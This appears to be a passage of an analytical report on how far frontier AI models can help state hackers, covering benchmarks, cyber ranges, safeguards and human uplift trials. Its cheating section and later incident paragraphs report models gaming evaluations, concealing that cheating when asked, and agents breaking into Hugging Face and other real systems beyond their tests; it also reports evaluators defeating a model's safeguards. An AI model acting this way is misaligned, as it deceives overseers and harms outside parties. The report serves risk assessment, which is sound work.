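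One attacker may also use several accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a cluster of Korean-language accounts that each concentrated on one kind of task, such as setting up private network connections or adapting browser extensions. Their activity resembled a reported campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, though OpenAI could not confirm a link to North Korea. If groups in Anthropic's sample divide their work this way, counting accounts would make one broad operation look like several narrow ones.

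Attackers also spread their work across different companies' models. One set of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for phishing messages and malware while looking into whether DeepSeek, a Chinese model, could automate more of the work. In its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI warns that attackers may use different models at different stages. An account that used Claude only to write malware may therefore belong to someone who used another company's model, or an open-weight one, once inside the victim's network.

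### What Verizon found in real breaches

Verizon compared Anthropic's data with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon's figures on how attackers use AI come from largely the same accounts as Anthropic's, so they are not independent evidence. But the breach data show what happened to victims, which Anthropic usually cannot observe.

When attackers used AI to help them get into a network, phishing made up 44 per cent of the techniques and exploiting software flaws 32 per cent. Phishing started 16 per cent of breaches, the same share as the year before, though one might expect that share to grow if AI made phishing much more effective. Verizon suggests that AI may help less experienced groups write better messages without fooling more organisations.

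This evidence is useful but far from conclusive. The share can stay constant while the number of successful attacks rises, if other kinds of breach are increasing too. Verizon studies breaches of organisations, so it would also miss an increase in fraud against individuals.

Software flaws, by contrast, became the most common way in, rising from 20 to 31 per cent of breaches. AI may have contributed, but attackers would have had more unpatched flaws to exploit even without it. In Verizon's data, the typical organisation had 16 flaws to fix from the US government's list of those that attackers are known to exploit, up from 11 a year earlier. The median time to fix one fully rose from 32 to 43 days.

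Verizon also tested whether AI was helping attackers use rare techniques. For each technique in Anthropic's data, it counted how many hacking tools and malicious programs in MITRE's catalogue used it. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of the 9,897 observations involved a technique with one known example or none, such as tampering with the software that runs before a computer's operating system loads.

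Verizon concludes that AI's main effect is "currently operational", meaning that it automates and scales up methods defenders already know how to detect. The test supports this for individual techniques. But it could not have revealed a technique missing from ATT&CK or a new combination of familiar techniques, like the one that set GTG-1002 apart.

### Did AI give attackers new capabilities?

In October 2025, OpenAI similarly found no new tactics and no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive capabilities. It based this on three hacking cases: Russian-speaking criminals, the Korean-language accounts, and the Chinese-language accounts that looked into DeepSeek. The Chinese-language group's targets, including Taiwan's semiconductor industry, fitted Chinese intelligence priorities.

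The details generally support OpenAI's conclusion. The Chinese-language group mainly wanted to write phishing messages and fix its tools faster. Its members discussed in detail how to encrypt their malware's communications, but then used a single unchanging key. OpenAI judged them competent but unsophisticated. The models refused openly malicious requests, so the Russian-speaking criminals asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them into malware elsewhere.

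OpenAI could not verify what any of the groups did outside its platform, so it may have missed ways the code helped them. It also used a narrow test, looking only for capabilities that attackers could not have obtained from public sources. An attacker who uses AI to finish a week's programming in an afternoon may get a lot of uplift without gaining any new capability by that standard.

OpenAI's conclusion also concerns models much weaker than those of late 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI rated a model, Astra, "Critical" for hacking ability for the first time (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI wrote that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's data and the breaches in Verizon's all predate Astra's release.

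## How well do AI systems perform on separate hacking tasks?

The best models now solve nearly all of some older hacking tests, and they can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. They do much worse at some later steps of an intrusion, such as hiding from security software. Researchers measure these skills with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that they give to different models under the same conditions. A benchmark can isolate one skill, but a high score doesn't show that a model could combine several skills to break into a whole network.

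### Puzzles and known flaws

The oldest hacking benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag tasks. Researchers hide a string of characters, the "flag", behind a deliberate weakness in a small program or website, and the model has to exploit the weakness to read the string. Scoring is automatic because the submitted string is either right or wrong. These puzzles test whether a model knows standard techniques and can apply them to a small target. Cybench, a set of 40 such tasks from 2024, was a standard test for a time.

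The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its own hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could do apprentice-level tasks in 2023, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience.

*CyberGym* (2025) tests models on real software, which is far larger than a puzzle, using 1,507 known flaws from 188 projects. In the main version, the model receives a description of a flaw and the project's code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. This tests whether the model can locate a flaw it has been told about, sometimes among millions of lines of code, but not whether it can turn the flaw into a working attack. CVE-Bench, a smaller set of 40 tasks, covers that next step for known flaws in web applications.

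When researchers launched the CyberGym benchmark in June 2025, the best systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst, puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 83.1 per cent in April 2026 and notes that several companies now claim more than 90 per cent. At that level a benchmark is close to saturated, meaning it can no longer separate good models from better ones. For example, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was hard to tell apart from Mythos Preview on several nearly saturated benchmarks, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

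ExploitBench, a newer test from Carnegie Mellon University, shows the difference more clearly. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. As Epoch AI explains, the test divides each exploit into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own commands, and gives a model credit for each one it completes. *ExploitGym* also starts from known flaws, but runs each task with and without standard defences, so it can show whether a model's attack still works against them.

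In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have already seen the answers, for instance in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra took control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote much less text to do so. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

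### Unknown flaws in real systems

Benchmarks of known flaws leave out the most valuable skill, finding zero-days. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, designed *FrontierCyber* to measure it. Each challenge uses a real system, such as a phone, a database or a browser, usually with its normal defences in place. Irregular sets the model's starting access and its objective, such as reading a protected file, but plants no flaw and gives no hint about where to look. The model proves success by retrieving a hidden string that only a successful attack reveals. Some challenges use old software with known flaws, and Irregular marks these separately.

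Makers of real software keep fixing it, and today's unknown flaw may be public next month. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same snapshot of the benchmark and at the same time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
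| All 226 challenges | 15% (34 solved) | 38% (86 solved) |

Irregular's difficulty ratings are forecasts based on features such as the system's complexity and the strength of its defences. They are not very accurate for these models. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The overall rise from 34 to 86 is therefore more informative than the results for the lower three tiers. The forecasts were more accurate for Elite challenges, which neither model solved.

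Astra's discoveries included a flaw that affected the latest release of a widely used open-source database. An attacker who could reach the server over the network could use the flaw to run commands and read the server's data. An intelligence service would value such a flaw. Astra also found a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which keeps web content away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found a way for an app with permission only to read text messages to change or delete them.

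### When is a model "Critical"?

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can do either of two things:

- without human help, find zero-days and write working exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems in real use
- given only a broad goal, devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish

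On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold for the Critical level. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only "High", the level below Critical.

The evidence other than the V8 results came from assessments led by security experts. Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

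These are serious attacks, and they fit the first condition better than the second. But OpenAI describes expert-led successes against one browser and one operating system, while its threshold requires "many" critical systems and no human intervention. Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two organisations may have used different targets, given the model different tasks or meant different things by "hardened". Astra was clearly well ahead of Sol, but whether it had crossed OpenAI's threshold was partly a matter of judgement.

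The V8 results also come from the version of Astra that OpenAI offers through Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives defenders wider access than ordinary customers get. A state hacker with an ordinary account would have to get around more safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of prompts designed to get around them, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

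### Anthropic, Google and Chinese models

Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and Mythos is open only to approved organisations (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding flaws than its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 had already beaten Claude Opus 5 by a wide margin on almost all the hacking tests that Anthropic reported.

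Opus 5 is therefore not Anthropic's strongest model at hacking, but it did best in a small comparison with Chinese models. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) used five software environments that were not public, to avoid contamination. Some contained flaws that the researchers had privately reported and the makers had not yet fixed. Models received a score from 0 to 1 for attacking each environment, with partial credit.

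| Model | Developer | Average attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba (China) | 0.53 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 0.04 |

The ranking is fragile because it rests on nine or ten comparisons per model and the models ran in different scaffolds. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line, so its score is weak evidence about Google's best models. Sol's low score is odd given its results elsewhere. Refusals probably do not fully explain it, because the newer GPT-6 Sol averaged only 0.12 in a separate experiment with Daybreak Blue access. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that Chinese models are far behind on every kind of hacking.

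Heldt and colleagues also tested three slightly older American models on 209 flaws that were already public. These models succeeded in 77 to 96 per cent of attacks, far above the scores on the non-public flaws. Contamination may explain some of that gap, but not necessarily all of it, because the public tasks also included information about how the program crashed and were scored differently.

### Hiding and keeping access

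An intelligence service usually wants to stay in a network for months, so it needs to evade detection as well as find flaws. In Irregular's tests of single skills, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for Sol. Its success rate at evasion was 52 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for Sol.

Models also struggle to keep access once they have it. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models limited access to compromised machines and told them to make that access last. The evaluators then cancelled the original login, restarted services or rebooted the machine, and checked whether the model still had access. Each model had three attempts at each of 203 tasks.

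Success rates ranged from 27.6 per cent for Kimi K2.6, an older Chinese model, to 44.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol with its best scaffold. Models often wrote a plausible configuration file but failed to get the operating system to accept it. On a subset of tasks with security controls switched on, success rates fell to between 5.5 and 13.3 per cent. The comparison did not include Astra or the Mythos models, so the best current models may do better.

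How much such weaknesses matter depends on how much time, money or expertise each step demands of an attacker. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and identified seven typical attack chains. The researchers then looked for bottlenecks, the steps that demand the most, and wrote 50 test challenges covering different stages of an attack. They mainly wanted to know whether AI could make the hard steps much easier, since help with a step that is already easy changes little.

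Suppose an intrusion takes two days of phishing, 30 days of searching for a flaw and eight days of work to stay hidden, 40 days in all. If AI halves the phishing time, the total falls only to 39 days. If it instead cuts the search to three days, the total falls to 13, and staying hidden becomes the longest step. The FrontierCyber and evasion results suggest this kind of shift. A state with experienced operators could gain a great deal from it because its staff already know how to stay hidden, while a novice would still be stuck at that step.

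### How long a task can a model finish?

Benchmark scores are hard to compare over time because researchers replace old tests once models have mastered them. Time horizons put progress on a single scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need for the task.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses a success rate of 80 per cent. The institute timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and had experts estimate the rest. It then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve that relates success to task length. In a simple version of such a curve, the chance of success on a task of length *ℓ* is

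*P(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ ℓ))*

Here *a* reflects the model's overall ability, and *b* reflects how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which *P* equals 0.8. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, it was 16 minutes.

AISI then fitted an exponential trend to the best models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. If a horizon starts at *H₀* and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is *H₀ × 2^(t/d)*. Starting from 16 minutes, the horizon after one year would be 45 minutes with an eight-month doubling time and 94 minutes with a 4.7-month doubling time. After two years, it would be just over two hours with the slower doubling and more than nine hours with the faster.

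Progress was soon faster than both estimates. By mid-2026, AISI estimated that the best models had a time horizon of roughly two hours. Growth from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to two hours would have taken about 14 months even at the faster estimated rate, but it took only about nine. This comparison slightly overstates the acceleration because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also substantially exceeded the trend that AISI had fitted to the best models.

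Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Leaving out any single model changed AISI's estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The latest horizons are much less certain because the tests have become too easy. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so researchers cannot see at what task length its success rate would begin to fall. AISI therefore cannot tell whether the recent jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

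### How much computing power did the model get?

AISI's horizons also depend on its decision to stop each attempt after 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. This limit keeps results comparable between models but understates what the models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' horizon from roughly two hours to 14.

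The token cap affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A model that runs out of tokens on a long task might therefore have finished it with more.

Newer models also make better use of a large token budget. With 50 million tokens, the trend for models from the past year was about 60 per cent steeper. That increase would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. The measured speed of progress therefore depends partly on the token budget evaluators choose.

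*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that larger token budgets also improved scores in mathematics and software engineering. It recommends reporting how performance changes with the budget instead of a single score. More tokens help less where a model cannot check its own work. Larger budgets help with hacking because the model can test whether an exploit works and try again if it doesn't.

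These budgets are well within a state's means. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, attempts of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. If an attempt costs $10 and one in 20 succeeds, each success costs $200. That would be a low price for a spy agency if the success were a usable zero-day and failed attempts did no harm, even though a 5 per cent success rate may look poor on a benchmark. Failures matter more inside a victim's network, where they can alert defenders.

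### Cheating

A limited budget makes scores too low, but cheating can make them too high. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that breaks the rules or falls outside the task. Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked the system they were running on or probed the testing software for the answer.

The five models AISI tested tried to cheat in 7.8 per cent (Mythos Preview) to 14.1 per cent (GPT-5.4) of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These figures include failed attempts, and AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that training affects cheating more than ability does.

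AISI reviews the records of its published tests by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated the results. Other checks are weaker, because models often didn't mention their cheating when asked and often didn't discuss it in their written reasoning. Manual review may also miss more cheating as models improve.

Cheating can involve skilled hacking. Heldt and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on the ExploitGym benchmark exploited previously unknown flaws to get past network restrictions. The agents broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while looking for the benchmark's solutions. An evaluator would have to discard any stolen answers, but the break-in was stronger evidence of hacking ability than most of the tasks could provide.

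### How far behind are open-weight models?

The strongest models in these tests belong to companies that can refuse requests and ban users. No company can block a state that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, and the state can retrain the model to remove refusals. How far open-weight models lag behind the strongest models therefore indicates how soon a state could have today's best abilities without oversight.

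In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between the leading open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, the Chinese GLM-5.2, was released in June 2026. On 70 separate hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, this lag means that open-weight models can handle tasks roughly a third to a half as long as the best closed models can.

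That estimate leaves out the big improvement from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which no open-weight model in the study had matched. Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model released in July, came closer but still fell well short. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government testing bodies, gave it 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never ran its own commands on any of the 41 flaws, while the best models did so on an average of 20. It did once complete an attack on a weakly defended simulated network.

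Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot later released the model's weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported.

The size of the gap also depends on the skill. In the test of keeping access to a machine, DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight Chinese model, succeeded on 37.9 per cent of tasks, close to the 42.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same scaffold. For some jobs, price may matter more than the difference in ability. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated the cost of DeepSeek V4-Pro at 28 cents.

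## Can AI systems break into a whole network unaided?

In simulations, the best models can now break into a whole network unaided. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research systems of a hardened simulated company in all 12 of its attempts, without human help. Until April 2026, AISI had not seen any model finish an attack on even a small network with weak security. Neither network had a security team responding to the attack, so it is less clear how these models would fare against a company that has one.

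### What a cyber range adds

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can safely attempt a whole attack. In a capture-the-flag task, the evaluator has picked the target and made sure it has a weakness. On a range, the model has to choose among many machines, keep track of what it has found and recognise when an approach isn't working. It may find a password on one machine that becomes useful only hours later, on another.

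AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag tasks. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. AISI therefore began to build its own networks, with a mix of operating systems and more realistic layouts.

Small error rates also matter much more in a long attack. If an attack needs *n* steps in a row and a model completes each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of finishing is *pⁿ*. With 32 steps and a 95 per cent chance at each, the chance of finishing is 19 per cent. If the model detects every failure and gets one more try, its chance at each step rises to 99.75 per cent and its chance of finishing to 92 per cent. Real steps differ in difficulty and are not independent, but the example shows why recovering from mistakes is so valuable. It also assumes that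 a second try is as likely to succeed as the first, which may not be true if the first has alerted a defender.

A model's results on the two kinds of test can differ widely. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of separate expert-level tasks in April 2026 but completed AISI's simulated attack on a company in only 3 of 10 attempts.

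### The Last Ones

That simulated attack is called The Last Ones. Its network has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and has to find weaknesses, steal passwords, move from machine to machine, take apart some software to see how it works, and extract data from a protected database. AISI divides this into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI deliberately built in the weaknesses, so there is always a route to the database.

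AISI reports how many runs reach the end and how many steps a model completes on average. It also groups the steps into nine milestones, described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The step count shows roughly where a model gets stuck, but not what share of the work it has done, because some steps are much harder than others.

AISI has tested models as old as GPT-4o on the range, though it gave the oldest ones a tenth of the token budget of later models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten runs. The other seven runs must have averaged about 18 steps.

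OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was next, finishing 2 of 10 runs according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI later put the figure at 3 of 10 and reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10. Ten runs are too few to rank models this close together, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. The progress since Opus 4.6 is much clearer, and by July, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed the whole simulation.

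A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed every time. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the industrial ones, so its failures are weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI drew no stronger conclusion because its test ranges had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms.

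### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. The hardest is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the first results.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped build the range and the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has separate systems for managing accounts in its corporate, management and research sections, so an intruder who takes over one section doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated computer, which keeps passwords for powerful accounts off ordinary machines.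 The network signs or encrypts internal traffic to make it harder to tamper with or read, and security software on individual machines looks for malicious activity.

The biggest change from The Last Ones is that AISI did not plant a route through the network. The models had to find mistakes that the range's designers and reviewers had missed, and there was no guarantee that any existed.

Each model started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login. AISI gave it no guidance beyond its goal, which was to recover a scrambled copy of the password for the research section's main administrator account. That copy would give it control of the section's Windows systems.

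| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time to succeed | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

Sol, released in July, could nearly complete The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy. Both Astra models always solved it, though an unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of its predecessor's time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

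Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 points out that AISI spent five months building the range, not attacking it, so the press reports that compare the two times don't show how AI attackers compare with human ones. AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, but its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

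How the models succeeded may matter more than how long they took. When known techniques failed, they formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of cryptography and the internals of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen a model do this on its earlier ranges. AISI says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, particularly the condition about new attack strategies, for which OpenAI's own September evidence was thinner.

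### Would safeguards have stopped the models?

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so its results don't show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on high-risk hacking help and vets people who want broader access.

In an earlier test of OpenAI's safeguards, AISI took only six hours to develop a way of prompting GPT-5.5 that defeated them on every malicious hacking request AISI tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked. Those results concern an older model, and getting a single prompt past the safeguards does not show that someone could hack for many hours under OpenAI's monitoring without interruption.

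Safeguards are no obstacle to a state that runs its own model. Those on recent open-weight models barely interfered with AISI's tests. Such a state is limited instead by its model's capability. On The Last Ones, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

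AISI estimates that a full-length run on one of its cyber ranges costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could match GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 abilities between January and April 2027. These dates may be too early, because the lag estimate excludes the leap of April 2026. A state could also have a better, unreleased model that outsiders could not test.

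### How much did the setup error help?

AISI intended the models to break in through the company's outward-facing machines. A router misconfiguration let the models pass off their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal servers immediately, though they still had no login. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", the position of an attacker who already has a foothold.

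This caveat matters little for a state that already has a foothold. Espionage groups regularly get one by phishing or with stolen passwords, as the Russian actor GTG-20006 did. They would have one advantage over the models, because a successful phishing attack usually gives them a working login.

The error matters far more for judging whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. The Last Ones also begins after the attacker has gained access to the network, so neither range shows a model getting into a company from the internet. The next version of Zero Energy will have one starting point outside the network and one inside, and AISI will test them separately.

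### What if someone had been watching?

Zero Energy's security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system monitored the network or responded to the attack. This caveat applies to any attacker, including a state that has its own AI model and initial access to the network.

GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours, and its fastest run took more than five. An alert security team could disconnect a suspicious machine long before then. The models also tested hypotheses on live servers, which tends to produce errors and unusual traffic that might have exposed them. Another reason for doubt is that GPT-6 Astra was hardly any better than Sol at evading detection in Irregular's tests.

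However, many real organisations would not react that quickly. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes two exercises by the US government's cyber defence agency in which authorised testers attacked organisations that run essential services. One security team isolated affected machines within minutes and the other never noticed the intrusion, but both organisations ended up fully compromised. Two cases are too few to establish how common either response is, but a test range without defenders is evidently a fair model of some important targets.

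There is little evidence on how AI attackers perform against an active opponent. Alias Robotics, a security company, tested them against an automated defender that closed off connections and changed the network's rules during the attack. The company reports in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 per cent, depending on the set-up, and that the defender stopped every attack in several "military-grade" configurations.

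The company was promoting its own technology, so these figures should be read with some caution. Even by these figures, more than half of the attacks still worked in at least one set-up. A defender that keeps changing a network's rules may also lock out staff as well as intruders, a problem that is easy to overlook in a test without real users. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, makes the related argument that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

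Evaluators could also make ranges more realistic by penalizing models for raising alarms, for example by ending a run as soon as the model does something that a competent security team would investigate. AISI's earlier ranges had no such penalty. In April AISI said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, but Zero Energy has only the automated part of this.

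### How well do ranges predict real attacks?

Zero Energy is easier to attack than real networks in some ways and harder in others. AISI had to switch off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because they did not work well in the simulation. That may have made an administrator's password easier to obtain. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran in mid-November. Real organisations also leave flaws open for weeks, and those in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to fix one fully.

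Other differences made the task harder. The company had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines, and the models could not use the internet to look up research or download tools. The network was also smaller than most and had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on. A larger network gives an attacker more ways in but is harder to navigate, so the net effect of size is unclear.

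The goal was also narrow, since a spy who controls the research systems still has to find the valuable files, get them out and perhaps keep access for months. But AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model, a bigger budget or help from a person could improve them. An intelligence service could supply all three. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

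In the summer of 2026, several tests of AI hacking abilities went wrong, and models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems. In one of these incidents, the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's system acted on its own, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). The ability to attack without human direction therefore carries over to real networks. But in most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, which is closer to The Last Ones than to Zero Energy.

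Attackers seem to have been slower to take advantage. In late September there was still no visible surge in attacks to match the warnings about AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining free agent frameworks designed for authorised security tests with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

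None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the NCSC says the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The rise was mainly in speed, scale and persistence, at lower cost. This fits the results from the weaker ranges, which suggest that models able to finish an attack on a poorly defended network are now cheap enough for many groups to use. It is weaker evidence about the most capable states, because the NCSC based its warning on incidents that organisations had noticed and reported, and a careful espionage service would try to keep its operations from being noticed.

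## Do people hack better with AI than without it?

In a trial published in November 2026, 13 of 20 security testers with an AI agent reached the inner parts of a simulated company network, compared with 3 of 20 testers without AI. Earlier trials, which mostly gave people chatbots, found gains in hacking success that were too small or uncertain to distinguish from chance. None of these trials tested officers or contractors of a state hacking service, so applying the results to states requires inference.

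### Trials with chatbots

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) tested 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge without AI, then an hour on a different challenge with Meta's Llama 3 405B. With the model, novices completed 22 per cent more phases of the attack and experts completed 6 per cent fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Because everyone worked without AI first, practice may explain some of the novices' improvement.

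RAND's trial for AISI avoided this problem by splitting its 157 participants equally between groups with AI and control groups without it. The sessions ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues describe the participants as novices and more technical people, but not expert hackers. They attempted three complete attack chains, which covered network operations, taking control of an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The AI group used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models at the time.

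On the easiest attack chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates of uplift in completing an attack were generally not statistically significant.

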